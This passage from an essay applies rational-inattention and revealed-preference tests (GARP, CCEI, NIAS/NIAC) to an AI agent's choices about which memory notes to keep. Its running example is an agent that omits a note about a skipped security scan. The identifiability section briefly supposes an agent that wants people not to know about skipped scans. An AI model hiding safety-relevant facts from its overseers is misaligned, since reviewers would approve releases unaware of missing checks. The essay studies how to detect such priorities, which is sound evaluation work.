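The calculations above assume that the agent knows what each note is worth. In practice it would have to find out, for example by checking whether a release is due or whether the repository already contains the command. These checks use tokens and effort, so the agent may reasonably skip some of them.

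In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay (2015) worked out the best strategy for someone in this position. Their decision maker has prior beliefs about the payoffs of several options. She can investigate them in any way she likes before picking one, but her payoff falls by λ for each unit by which she reduces her uncertainty. Matějka and McKay measure uncertainty by Shannon entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where the sum runs over the possible situations and *p* is the probability of each. Entropy is highest when many situations are equally likely, and the reduction in her payoff is proportional to the expected number of yes-or-no questions she would have to ask.

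Under the best strategy, the probability that she picks option *i* is

Pᵢ = Pᵢ⁰ e^(vᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ Pⱼ⁰ e^(vⱼ/λ)

Here vᵢ is the true payoff of option *i*. Pᵢ⁰ is the probability that she picks that option, averaged over all the situations she considers possible, so it depends on her prior beliefs and on λ but not on the facts of the present case. For an agent choosing between notes, vᵢ is the value of note *i*, *w* × *q* × *d*.

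*Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) describes λ as the payoff a person gives up for each unit of information. When λ is zero, she always picks the best option. As λ rises, she learns less and relies more on her prior beliefs. The table applies the formula to the running example, where the two notes are worth 1.8 and 1.0, assuming the agent can't tell them apart before it starts checking.

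| λ | Chance that the agent keeps the test command |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 98% |
| 0.8 | 73% |
| 4 | 55% |

The agent now keeps or drops each note with some probability instead of following a sharp rule. The closer the notes are in value, the less a mistake loses and the more often the agent makes one. The probabilities depend only on the ratio of the values to λ, so doubling every *w* has the same effect as halving λ. An agent that chooses more reliably than another may therefore care more about the outcomes, or it may just need less effort to check.

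Prior beliefs can lead even the best strategy to drop the note about the scan in most of the sessions where it is worth more than the command. Suppose the release is far off in four sessions out of five, and the note is then worth 1.0. In the other one, the release is closer, *q* is 0.3, and the note is worth 3.0. The command is always worth 1.8. If λ is 0.8, the best strategy keeps the command 97% of the time when the release is far off. It still keeps the command 70% of the time when the release is closer, because checking carefully enough to catch most of those sessions would take more effort than it would be worth.

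Once λ rises above about 1.05 in this example, the agent does best to stop checking and always keep the command. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) describes this as forming a consideration set, where some options are never chosen. An agent could therefore give skipped scans a heavy weight, use its attention optimally and still never record one.

Matějka and McKay point out that their results depend crucially on measuring the cost of information by entropy. Random variation in an agent's choices is also weak evidence that attention is costly, because it can have other causes. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, and *Limited Memory, Learning, and Stochastic Choice* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2026) shows that limited memory can also produce probabilistic choices if a decision maker recalls only a random part of past experience.

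An experimenter can tell some of these explanations apart by offering duplicate options. Suppose the agent is offered the note about the scan and two equivalent wordings of the test command. In the standard logit model, which has the same formula without the P⁰ terms, adding the second wording lowers the chance of keeping the note about the scan from 27% to 16% when λ is 0.8. A rationally inattentive agent that knows the two wordings are equivalent ignores the extra one, so the chance stays at 27%.

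### When memory itself is costly

In Matějka and McKay's model, the decision maker incurs a penalty for learning and then acts at once, so she never has to remember anything. Azeredo da Silveira, Sung and Woodford (2020), in *Optimally Imprecise Memory and Biased Forecasts*, put the penalty on memory instead, and it rises with the memory's precision. Their forecaster sees a new number each period and tries to estimate the long-run average of the process that generates the numbers. She sees the current number perfectly, but all she has from the past is a noisy memory of what she knew one period earlier.

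In the simplest version, where the numbers are independent of one another, the best memory is a single noisy running estimate. The forecaster doesn't keep a separate record of each number, and she drops any detail that wouldn't improve her later estimates. Each period she combines the new number with her estimate and carries the result forward with some loss of precision. Because of this loss, she never learns the average exactly, however long she watches, and older numbers count for less and less, although they are just as relevant as recent ones. If her initial uncertainty about the average is as large as the variation in individual numbers, and her memory can carry about 1.7 bits from one period to the next, the model gives a number from ten periods ago only about 2% of the weight of the latest one.

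Neligh (2022) also predicts that older memories will be less accurate, but for a different reason. As Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues describe his model, the decision maker keeps a separate noisy record of each observation and chooses only how precise it is at first. The record then decays at a rate she can't control, so her priorities would show in how precisely she first recorded something. In a third model, by Afrouzi and colleagues (2023), memory stores everything perfectly and only retrieval takes effort, so she can recall old observations as well as recent ones.

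Which prediction applies to an agent depends on how its memory works. A line in a text file doesn't fade, so an agent that only adds lines shouldn't lose old facts before recent ones, although it may have trouble finding them. An agent that repeatedly condenses its whole memory is much closer to Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues' forecaster. Each rewrite could favour recent work, so a note about a scan skipped in the first week might be gone by the fifth week. Their model is less informative about how well a high *w* would protect the note. Its losses grow smoothly with the size of the forecasting error, so it has no equivalent of a single rare fact that could prevent a disaster.

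In the model, how much an agent remembers can be very sensitive to the cost of memory. In one case that Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues work through, a slight increase in that cost changes the best strategy from keeping a fairly informative memory to keeping none. Two agents with identical priorities and nearly identical costs could therefore differ greatly in what they store, with one keeping a useful summary and the other nothing.

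## Testing whether retention choices are consistent

Combining many choices to estimate an agent's weights makes sense only if one set of weights could have produced them all. Economists have two kinds of test for this. The first is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), the exact form of Afriat's rule that choices must not form a cycle. The second is Caplin and Dean's test, which consists of two conditions, No Improving Action Switches (NIAS) and No Improving Attention Cycles (NIAC).

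### GARP with notes priced in tokens

Suppose an experimenter gives the payments agent a memory limit of 200 tokens for two kinds of note: commands, and safety notes such as a record of a skipped scan. Each note is one line. In one run, the harness counts every command as 10 tokens and every safety note as 20, and in the other run it swaps these numbers. Both runs start from a copy of the same session, which contains more of each kind than the agent can save. In the table, (4, 8) means four commands and eight safety notes.

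| Choice when commands cost 10 and safety notes 20 | Choice when commands cost 20 and safety notes 10 | Cost of the second choice at the first prices | Cost of the first choice at the second prices | GARP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (4, 8) | (8, 4) | 160 | 160 | Fails |
| (12, 4) | (4, 12) | 280 | 280 | Passes |
| (20, 0) | (10, 0) | 100 | 400 | Passes |

The agent in the top row contradicts itself. At the first prices it chose (4, 8), although (8, 4) would have cost only 160 tokens and left 40 for extra notes. If more notes are better, it must prefer (4, 8) to (8, 4). But at the second prices it chose (8, 4) when (4, 8) would have cost only 160 tokens, which implies the opposite preference. The agent in the middle row could not contradict itself this way, because each time it chose, its other choice was over budget.

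In general, let *x*ₜ be the bundle of notes the agent chose at prices *p*ₜ, and let *p*ₜ·*x*ₛ be the cost of bundle *x*ₛ at those prices. The agent directly reveals that it prefers *x*ₜ to *x*ₛ if *p*ₜ·*x*ₛ ≤ *p*ₜ·*x*ₜ, meaning that *x*ₛ was within its budget when it chose *x*ₜ. It reveals the same preference indirectly if a chain of direct comparisons leads from *x*ₜ to *x*ₛ. GARP requires that whenever *x*ₜ is revealed preferred to *x*ₛ in either way, *p*ₛ·*x*ₜ ≥ *p*ₛ·*x*ₛ. The preferred bundle must have cost at least as much as the other one when the agent chose the other one. With only two kinds of note, every violation includes two choices that directly contradict each other. With three or more kinds, longer cycles can occur, like those researchers look for when models choose between tasks.

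Afriat's theorem explains why this condition matters. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, sets it out for testing language models. A finite set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous utility function, with more notes always better and diminishing returns, would have led to every one of them. An equivalent condition is that numbers *u*ₜ and *λ*ₜ > 0 exist such that, for every pair of choices,

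*u*ₛ − *u*ₜ ≤ *λ*ₜ *p*ₜ·(*x*ₛ − *x*ₜ)

Here *u*ₜ is the utility of bundle *x*ₜ, and *λ*ₜ is roughly the extra utility that one more token would have added. A computer can check these inequalities quickly, and any solution gives a utility function that fits the choices.

Many functions usually fit the same choices. For the agent in the middle row, the inequalities require only that neither bundle's utility exceed the other's by more than 80 times the relevant *λ*. So its two choices fit a preference for (12, 4) over (4, 12) and the opposite preference equally well. The choices do show that the agent didn't give up two commands for one more safety note at the first prices, or two safety notes for one more command at the second, though it could have made either trade.

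A different mistake is to assume that consistent choices are good ones. The agent in the bottom row never saves a safety note, however little it would have to give up to do so, and it is perfectly consistent. As Andrews points out, behaviour can fit a well-defined utility function that is terrible.

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and an agent that slips once in a hundred choices fails it. Afriat therefore proposed a measure of how badly choices fail, now called the Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI). It relaxes the test by counting a choice as revealing a preference only over bundles that cost no more than a fraction *e* of what the agent spent. The CCEI is the largest *e* at which the contradictions disappear. In the top row, the rejected bundles cost 160 out of 200 tokens, so the CCEI is 0.8. An index of 1 normally means the choices pass GARP, but Andrews notes an exception when a rejected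 bundle cost exactly as much as the chosen one. This can easily happen with round token prices, and drawing the prices at random from a continuous range avoids it.

GARP also assumes that the notes are equally useful in every run, so in the model *w* × *q* × *d*, only the token prices may change. If one run precedes a release and the other precedes a change of colours, an agent with stable weights could fail the test. The agent's assigned role should also stay the same. Andrews reports a study by Wen (2025) in which personas such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced models' compliance with GARP.

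The choices recorded in an ordinary memory store often can't violate GARP. If the relative amounts of space that different kinds of note take up never change, an agent that always fills its memory can't contradict itself, even when the memory limit changes, because a larger limit allows every combination of notes that a smaller one does. The test needs occasions when one kind of note began to take up more space relative to another, for instance because a new template made every safety note twice as long.

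### NIAS and NIAC with room for one fact

In Caplin and Dean's test, the experimenter sets the payoffs, and the cost of information is the unknown.

Suppose an agent learns two yes-or-no facts, A and B, and has room to save one of them. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. A later session, which has only the memory store, must answer a question about each fact. In one condition, a correct answer about A earns 10 points and a correct answer about B earns 2. In the other condition, the values are swapped. The experimenter tells the agent the point values before it writes its note.

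NIAS concerns how the later session uses its memory. Let *P*(*a*, *f*) be how often the session gives the answers *a* when the facts are *f*, and let *u*(*a*, *f*) be the payoff. For every pair of answers *a* that the session gives and every alternative *b*,

Σ *P*(*a*, *f*) *u*(*a*, *f*) ≥ Σ *P*(*a*, *f*) *u*(*b*, *f*)

where the sums run over the possible facts. In words, the session could not have earned more by always giving *b* on the occasions when it gave *a*. A session that read "A is yes" and then answered no would fail.

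NIAC concerns what the agent chose to save. Let *V*(*i*, *j*) be the expected payoff under the stakes of condition *i* if the session had the information from condition *j* and used it as well as possible:

*V*(*i*, *j*) = Σₐ max_b Σ_f *Pⱼ*(*a*, *f*) *uᵢ*(*b*, *f*)

NIAC requires that for every cycle of conditions 1, 2, …, *J*,

*V*(1, 1) + *V*(2, 2) + … + *V*(*J*, *J*) ≥ *V*(1, 2) + *V*(2, 3) + … + *V*(*J*, 1)

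Passing the saved information around the conditions must not raise the total payoff. A piece of information costs the same to acquire or keep whatever the stakes, so moving it between conditions leaves the total cost unchanged. If the total payoff went up, the agent's original choices can't have been optimal. Caplin and Dean proved that NIAS and NIAC together are also sufficient, meaning that if both hold, some cost of information explains everything the agent did.

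In the example, the session answers correctly about the saved fact and guesses about the other one. Saving the more valuable fact therefore earns 10 + 1 = 11 points, and saving the less valuable one earns 2 + 5 = 7.

| What the agent saves | Payoff at stakes 10 and 2 | Payoff at stakes 2 and 10 | Total | Total if the notes are swapped | NIAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The fact with the higher stakes | 11 | 11 | 22 | 14 | Passes |
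| The fact with the lower stakes | 7 | 7 | 14 | 22 | Fails |
| Always A | 11 | 7 | 18 | 18 | Passes |

The agent that always saves A ignores the stakes but still passes, because its notes are the same in both conditions and swapping them changes nothing. NIAC allows any cost of information, so the cost of saving B may have been too high.

In a third condition, A is worth nothing and B is worth 10 points. Suppose the agent now saves B and earns 10 points. This shows that it can save B, but its choices still satisfy NIAC. It earns 7 + 10 = 17 points across the second and third conditions, and swapping the notes between them would earn 11 + 5 = 16. Cost can still explain the choices if saving B costs between 4 and 5 points more than saving A.

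But if each fact takes up one short line, an extra cost of that size is hard to believe. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) gives a stricter condition for agents with a fixed capacity, called No Improving Switches (NIS). It requires *V*(*i*, *i*) ≥ *V*(*i*, *j*) for every pair of conditions separately, so a gain from switching notes in one condition can no longer be offset by a loss in another. The agent that saved A at stakes of 2 and 10 fails, because it earned 7 points when it could have earned 11 with a note it was able to write. NIS suits a memory store with a hard limit and notes of equal length. An agent that saved A in all three conditions would still pass, because nothing would show that it could have saved B.

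### Assigned stakes and the agent's own choices

The two kinds of test measure different things about priorities. In a NIAS and NIAC test, the experimenter decides that A is worth 10 points and B is worth 2. An agent that passes by saving the more valuable fact each time has shown that it responds to assigned stakes. If the payments agent passed such a test with a large payoff for remembering skipped scans, the result wouldn't show whether it would record a skipped scan when nobody had offered points.

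A GARP test doesn't require anyone to assign values to the notes. The experimenter varies how much of the agent's budget each kind of note uses, and the agent decides which to save. If it keeps saving some safety notes as they use more of the budget, and its choices stay consistent, those choices put bounds on how much it is willing to give up for such notes. This ranking may still come from the harness's ordinary instructions, so consistency alone can't show that it comes from anything beyond the prompt.

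A reader could also run the NIAS and NIAC inequalities with the payoffs left unknown. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) presents this version as a search for any payoffs and information costs that satisfy the inequalities across at least two environments. This version is far too easy to pass to recover an agent's own weights, because if every outcome is worth zero, no switch can improve anything.

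The tests are nevertheless closely related. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy showed that NIAC amounts to Afriat-type inequalities with every multiplier *λ* set to 1. Information replaces the bundle of goods, expected payoff replaces utility, and the unknown to reconstruct is the cost. One piece of information counts as "more" than another if adding noise to the first could produce the second.

Fixing the multipliers makes NIAC stricter than the general condition. For example, an agent might save a single yes-or-no fact in a condition where it pays 2 points, but not in one where it pays 10. If the agent guesses when it hasn't saved the fact, it earns an average of 2 + 5 = 7 points. Swapping the choices would give 1 + 10 = 11, so the agent fails NIAC. It passes when the multipliers are free, because a point in the high-stakes condition can then count for no more than a fifth of a point in the other.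 NIAC therefore assumes that a point is worth the same to the agent in every condition.

### Dean and Neligh's experiments on people

Dean and Neligh (2023) tested these conditions on people in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*. In one experiment, 52 people looked at screens of 100 coloured balls and judged whether 49 or 51 of them were red. A correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, each worth a one-percentage-point chance of winning $40. Everyone did 50 rounds at each reward level.

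Accuracy rose with the reward, from 67% at 5 points to 71%, 72% and 75% at 95 points. In their reanalysis of the pooled data, Caplin and colleagues found that both NIAS and NIAC hold. If people had swapped the attention they gave the 5-point and 40-point screens, for example, they would have gained about 0.2 points on the 5-point screens and lost about 1.6 on the 40-point screens. NIS fails (p < 0.01), because people could have done better at low rewards by giving the attention they gave at high ones. They seem to have treated attention as effortful and given more of it when the reward was higher, which a fixed capacity can't explain.

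The other experiment showed 55 people seven equations, of which either three or four were correct, and offered rewards of 5 and 95 points. Accuracy rose from about 83% at the lower reward to 84% at the higher one. NIAS and NIAC held again, but the change in accuracy was too small to rule out a fixed capacity (p = 0.38).

Performance can stay flat as rewards rise because extra effort doesn't help. Caplin and colleagues also reanalysed work by Dewan and Neligh (2020), who had 81 people count dots and judge the size of angles. Higher rewards clearly improved the counting but barely changed the judgements of angles, perhaps because looking harder at an angle doesn't help much. Similarly, an agent that writes the same notes at every stake may be indifferent to the stakes, or it may already be doing as well as it can. An experimenter can check by telling the agent exactly which note would help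 and seeing whether it then scores higher in later sessions.

### Fitting language models as rationally inattentive agents

The best-known attempt to apply NIAS and NIAC to a language model is *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models* (Jain and Krishnamurthy, 2025), which first appeared as a preprint in 2024. Jain and Krishnamurthy had an agent based on Meta's LLaMA model sort texts into six levels of hate speech. From 200 pairs of true and chosen levels, they reconstructed payoffs that would make the agent's behaviour optimal. The payoffs were higher for correct classifications than for most errors, and highest for correctly identifying the most toxic texts. They concluded that such agents behave as rationally inattentive utility maximisers.

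This evidence is weaker than it sounds because nobody assigned the payoffs, so Jain and Krishnamurthy could choose them to fit. They acknowledge that trivial payoffs can pass, so they select the payoffs that satisfy the inequalities by the widest margin. That picks one answer from a large set without showing that it is right. By their formulas, a test with six levels and only two environments has 74 free numbers to satisfy 62 inequalities. The high payoff for the most toxic texts may mean only that extreme hate speech is the easiest kind to recognise.

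They also motivate the model by the resemblance between rational inattention and self-attention, the operation by which a language model weights different parts of its input. *Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention* (2026) develops that connection mathematically. But the resemblance gives little reason to expect rationally inattentive behaviour. In a standard model, self-attention takes the same amount of computation wherever the weights fall, so it doesn't by itself require more computation for better information.

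Caplin and colleagues describe a clearer result for an algorithm trained to identify pneumonia from chest X-rays. Its predictions satisfied NIAS and NIAC but violated NIS, the same pattern found in the people judging coloured balls.

More recent evidence casts doubt on whether language models allocate scarce resources well enough for the theory to apply. *$R^3$-Bench* (2026) gave models a budget to share across several tasks and compared the results with an ideal allocation, based on what each model could solve when it worked on the tasks separately. On one set of mathematics problems, the shortfall ranged from about 4% for a mid-ranked model to 44% for the model with the highest general capability score. Capability didn't predict good allocation across the models tested. A model that divides a shared budget this badly may also choose badly what to remember, and someone who assumed its choices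 were optimal would mistake its errors for priorities.

### How many conditions and repeats a test needs

Passing a consistency test means little if an agent that chose at random would usually pass too. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, 2022) compares this to a student who passes a ten-question multiple-choice exam by guessing every answer. The usual remedy is to simulate random choosers and count how many fail.

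The token example does poorly by this standard. At each set of prices, 11 bundles of whole lines use exactly 200 tokens, and 4 of them would use fewer tokens at the other prices. A violation occurs only when the agent chooses such a bundle in both runs, so random choices fail 16 times in 121, or 13% of the time. With five runs at each set of prices, the failure rate rises to 80%, and with ten it rises to 98%.

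Repeating the test creates a new difficulty because language models' outputs are usually somewhat random. Suppose an agent chooses (12, 4) at one set of prices and (4, 12) at the other 90% of the time, but chooses (4, 8) and (8, 4) respectively the rest of the time. With ten runs at each set of prices, it has a 42% chance of failing GARP, even though it is mostly consistent. Averaging the runs removes the contradiction but also hides pure randomness, because a uniformly random agent's choices average (10, 5) and (5, 10), which pass GARP. A better method is to calculate the CCEI from the individual choices and compare it with the scores of simulated random agents that face the same prices.

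A test can also tolerate a few errors if it includes enough different choices. In *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), 9% of random choosers pass one short test when no errors are allowed, and 41% pass when two are allowed. In a combined version with more choices, 0.05% pass with no errors allowed and 1.4% with two.

Dividing the notes into many categories makes GARP a much weaker test. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, simulated random choices with prices that varied about as much as those of real groceries. With 10 budgets and 9 kinds of good, over 90% of random choosers passed. With 50 budgets and 20 kinds of good, 95% passed. An agent whose notes are coded into twenty topics will therefore appear consistent almost whatever it does, so two or three broad kinds of note make a far better test.

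A consistency test can be powerful enough that random choices would almost always fail it. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) tested how a GPT model divided budgets between two goods, using budgets at which 99.9% of simulated random choosers failed. Andrews reports that the model's average CCEI was above 0.997 in all four areas tested (risk, time, social preferences and food). These results are about spending and may not carry over to notes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes findings of this kind as sensitive to the prompt, the model, its version and the subject matter.

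For NIAC, the two-fact example gives a simple rule. If a correct answer about A pays *a*, a correct answer about B pays *b*, and the agent saves A in a share *s* of sessions, its expected payoff is

*a*/2 + *b* + *s*(*a* − *b*)/2

NIAC then requires only that *s* never falls as *a* − *b* rises. Ignoring ties, an agent whose notes are random and unrelated to the stakes will pass half the time with two conditions, one time in 6 with three, one time in 24 with four, and one time in 120 with five. Five levels of stakes, from 10 and 2 to 2 and 10, would therefore make a good test. An agent that always saves A passes however many levels there are, so the experimenter must also check that *s* changes.

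The number of repeats needed depends on how strongly the agent responds. Standard sample-size calculations give the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting the response, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

| How often the agent saves A at stakes of 10 and 2 | How often it saves A at stakes of 2 and 10 | Sessions needed in each condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 45% | About 310 |
| 60% | 40% | About 80 |
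| 70% | 30% | About 20 |

Detecting a small effect takes many repeats. Dean and Neligh had 2,600 judgements at each reward level, but in Caplin and colleagues' analysis of their data, the rise in accuracy from 72% to 75% between the top two levels was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

Each repeat should start from a fresh copy of the same session, since notes left over from an earlier run would make the results depend on one another. The order of the options also matters. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) studied how twelve models chose between investments. The models ranked the options consistently, but moving an option to a different position could change how strongly a model favoured it. An experimenter should therefore present fact A first in half the sessions and fact B first in the other half.

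For models whose internals they can inspect, Buchanan and Foster read the probability of each choice from a single pass, so they don't need to sample repeatedly. This works when the choice is a single token, such as "A" or "B". An agent that reasons at length and then writes a note in its own words still has to be run many times. At the 60% and 40% rates in the table, a test with five levels of stakes would take about 400 sessions.

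## Separating priorities from beliefs, costs and habits

An agent's choices can pass every consistency test and still fit many sets of priorities. In the payments project, the agent kept the test command, worth 1.8 to it, and dropped the note about the skipped scan, but three quite different agents would make the same choices.

| Agent | *w* | *q* | *d* | Value of the scan note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
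| Cares a lot, thinks a release is unlikely | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Cares little, thinks a release is as likely as not | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Cares enormously, expects the next session to find the facts in a log | 40 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.0 |

More choices of the same kind wouldn't tell these agents apart. Each choice depends only on the product *w* × *q* × *d*, so all three agents would keep the same notes at every memory limit and token price. Economists call this an identification problem. These data don't identify an agent's priorities, because even an unlimited amount would not single out one explanation.

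### Other causes of the same choice

At least six causes other than priorities can determine which note an agent keeps, and two of them are its beliefs about *q* and *d*. The table shows how each cause could make an agent more likely to keep the test command, and what an experimenter could change to detect it.

| Cause | How it could favour the test command | What to change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected demand | The agent expects every session to run the tests and few to release the program | The stated chance of a release |
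| Ease of recovery | The agent expects later sessions to find the skipped scan in a log | Whether later sessions can read the log |
| Writing cost | The agent can copy the command but would have to compose the scan note | Offer both notes ready-written, at the same length |
| Training convention | Training rewarded notes that contain commands | Make the command useless to later sessions |
| Prompt wording | The instructions ask for "useful commands" | The wording of the instructions |
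| Lack of skill | The agent doesn't realise that a release depends on the scan | Tell the agent which decision each note affects |

Even a small effort of writing can change what the agent keeps. If *w* is 10 and the chance of a release is 0.3, the scan note is worth 3.0, which is 1.2 more than the command. The agent would still keep the command if it counted the effort of composing the note as a loss of more than 1.2.

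Prompt wording also differs between harnesses. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, publishes a memory prompt that makes learning from interactions with the user "a top priority". An agent with that prompt might save every user complaint and very little about the project, which would look like deference to the user.

Habits from training are harder to detect because they can persist when the prompt changes. Observing the agent for longer in the same situation usually won't help. Denti and Ravid (2023), in *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention*, compared players who choose what to learn at a cost with players who simply receive their information. For almost all payoffs, the two kinds can produce practically the same behaviour in any one game. Likewise, an agent that saves commands out of habit and one that has worked out that they are useful may write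 identical notes for months. Their notes should differ once commands stop being useful, for instance when the next session will only edit a text document. If the agent understood what that session would involve and still saves the test command, habit becomes the better explanation.

### Hausman's objection

The philosopher Daniel Hausman has argued that choices alone can't reveal preferences. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), he called the notion of revealed preference unclear and recommended abandoning it. In *Revealed-Preference Theory* (2011), he argued that economists treat preferences as subjective states that determine choices only in combination with beliefs, even though some economists say they define preferences by choices.

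Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, gives the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because he believes it is avocado cream. Anyone who concluded that Sam likes eating wasabi this way would probably predict his next meal wrongly. Similarly, an agent may leave out the skipped scan because it wrongly believes that a log will show it, not because it considers the scan unimportant.

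A defender of revealed preference can reply that beliefs are part of the circumstances of a choice. On this view, preferring falafel to kebab means choosing falafel while believing it to be falafel. Beck reports Guala's answer that this brings back the psychological concepts the theory was supposed to remove. That is a serious problem for anyone who defines preferences as patterns of choice. It matters much less to someone examining a memory store, who needs choices only as evidence and can also collect evidence about beliefs.

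An experimenter can influence an agent's beliefs, for example by telling it the chance that the program will be released. Measuring those beliefs is harder because, as Beck notes, they can be inferred from behaviour only if the agent's preferences are already known. A carefully designed bet requires very little knowledge of those preferences. The experimenter lets the agent choose between winning a point if the program is released and winning a point if a random draw with a 30% chance of success succeeds. An agent that prefers the first bet thinks a release is more than 30% likely. This holds however much the agent values a point, provided that it would rather win than lose and doesn't care which bet it wins by. Asking the agent for a number is simpler, but its answer may not match the belief behind its notes.

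Even perfect knowledge of an agent's beliefs might not be enough to infer its priorities from its choices. Berneman (2016), in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, accepts that choices may require both preferences and beliefs but denies that the two are sufficient. For notes, skill is an obvious missing factor. An agent may want the next session to know about the skipped scan, and correctly believe that no log exists, yet write a line too vague to act on.

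### What choices can and can't identify

Several general results show how much an observer can infer from an agent's choices, but each assumes something that the reader of a memory store may not know.

**Known payoffs.** For an observer who knows the payoffs and prior beliefs, Caplin and Dean's approach also puts limits on the cost of information. Let *C*(*i*) be the cost of the information that the decision maker uses in condition *i*, and let *V*(*i*, *j*) again be the payoff at the stakes of condition *i* from the information used in condition *j*. Then

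*V*(*j*, *i*) − *V*(*j*, *j*) ≤ *C*(*i*) − *C*(*j*) ≤ *V*(*i*, *i*) − *V*(*i*, *j*)

This is how the agent's choices in the earlier two-fact example implied that saving fact B cost between 4 and 5 points more than saving fact A. With enough conditions, the bounds can become very tight, but they are always bounds on costs. An observer who got the payoffs wrong would also get the costs wrong.

Caplin and Dean also consider an observer who knows neither the payoffs nor the beliefs. Once they rule out the trivial answer that every outcome is worth the same, some behaviour fails the test. Suppose one of two boxes holds a good prize, and a woman can either find out which box it is or take an identical prize that is guaranteed. She ignores the guaranteed prize and finds the right box every time. When the guaranteed prize is withdrawn, she stops looking and always opens the same box. If looking had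 a cost, she should have taken the guaranteed prize, and if it had none, she should have kept looking. No combination of payoffs, beliefs and costs can explain both choices. When behaviour passes the test, this shows only that at least one combination fits, and there may be many.

All of this assumes that the agent chooses well given its beliefs and costs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They divide an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all its biases. They then prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour.

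The natural response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together, and find that it favours the wrong explanations. Suppose an agent always records skipped scans. These accounts all fit:

- It wants people to know about skipped scans and plans well.
- It wants nothing and follows a fixed script.
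- It wants only to perform whatever action it in fact performs.
- It wants people not to know about skipped scans, and always does the opposite of what would serve its aims.

Saying that the agent follows a script, or that it wants to do whatever it does, is among the shortest ways to describe it. The perverse agent is barely longer to describe than the sensible one, since it only reverses the signs of the planner and the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that observing the agent in more environments may not remove the ambiguity, because their observer already knows everything the agent would do.

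To get any further, an observer needs what they call normative assumptions, about the agent's wants or its rationality, that observation can't supply. They point out that people constantly judge one another's aims and often agree, so people must share such assumptions. For an agent's notes, a reasonable assumption is that the agent pursues its own aims about as competently as it pursues assigned ones. If it saves the more valuable fact whenever a task assigns the points, it probably isn't choosing perversely when it sets the weights itself. This still assumes that it was trying to earn the points, which few people would doubt but the data alone don't establish. The fixed script deserves more attention than the perverse agent, because training could plausibly produce something close to a script.

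In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which reward functions an observer could not tell apart, even if the observer had unlimited data and knew how the agent turns rewards into behaviour. For example, the agent's behaviour may reveal only the expected reward of each action, not how that reward is divided among the possible outcomes.

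The payments project has this ambiguity. Suppose the chance of a release is 0.1 and no log exists. One agent loses 10 if it leaves out the scan note and the release goes ahead, and nothing otherwise. Another loses 1 whenever it leaves out the note, whether or not the release goes ahead, which is one way to model a habit. Both have an expected loss of 1.0 from leaving out the note, so they make the same choices. If the chance of a release rises to 0.3, the first agent's expected loss rises to 3.0 and the second agent's stays at 1.0. If the command is worth 1.8, only the first agent switches to the scan note.

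Skalse and colleagues prove a much more general version of this. If an action's outcomes have different probabilities in a new environment, a reward function learned in the old one may be compatible with almost any preferences the agent might have there. The result requires that rewards can depend on outcomes as well as actions, as *w* does. The product *w* × *q* × *d* is enough to predict the agent's notes under unchanged conditions, but someone deciding whether to let the agent handle more releases has to separate its parts.

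Some randomness in an agent's choices can help reveal its priorities. Error-free comparisons between two options show only which one the agent prefers. If the agent errs more often when the options are close in value, the error rate also shows how close they are. Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference depends heavily on the exact pattern of errors. They also prove that combining two data sources with different ambiguities leaves less ambiguity than either source alone, and suggest collecting data from several environments. For a memory store, this means varying the conditions in which the agent writes its notes.

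An observer who doesn't know what information people had when they chose can look for a range of possible preferences instead of a single answer. In *Identification and Inference in Discrete Choice Models with Imperfect Information*, Gualdani and Sinha (2020) place no limits on what decision makers learn before they choose. They assume only that people start from a common family of prior beliefs, update those beliefs correctly, and choose the option with the highest expected payoff. The range then includes every set of preferences that could have produced the choices under some pattern of information.

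Gualdani and Sinha applied the method to survey data from the 2017 UK general election. They estimated voters' preferences first under the usual assumption, that voters know everything relevant about the parties, and then under the opposite one, that voters know nothing about candidates' qualities or the parties' positions on less publicised issues. They then repeated the analysis without assuming anything about this knowledge. Several conclusions about voters' preferences that followed from the first two assumptions no longer clearly held. In simulations, wrong assumptions about information also produced estimates far from the true preferences.

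The same caution applies to the payments agent. Its choice of the command implies an upper limit of 18 on *w* only if *q* is 0.1 and no log exists. If *q* could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.5, the limit rises to 36, and if *q* could be zero, there is no limit.

### Changing one factor at a time

In *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, Kristensen and Zhu (2026) study decision makers who have beliefs about their payoffs and can learn more at a cost. If the researcher knows little about the structure of the problem and has no factor that affects payoffs, beliefs or information costs without affecting the other two, the researcher can infer very little from the choices. With such factors and enough structure, the researcher can infer the main components of payoffs and information costs, even without knowing the decision makers' beliefs.

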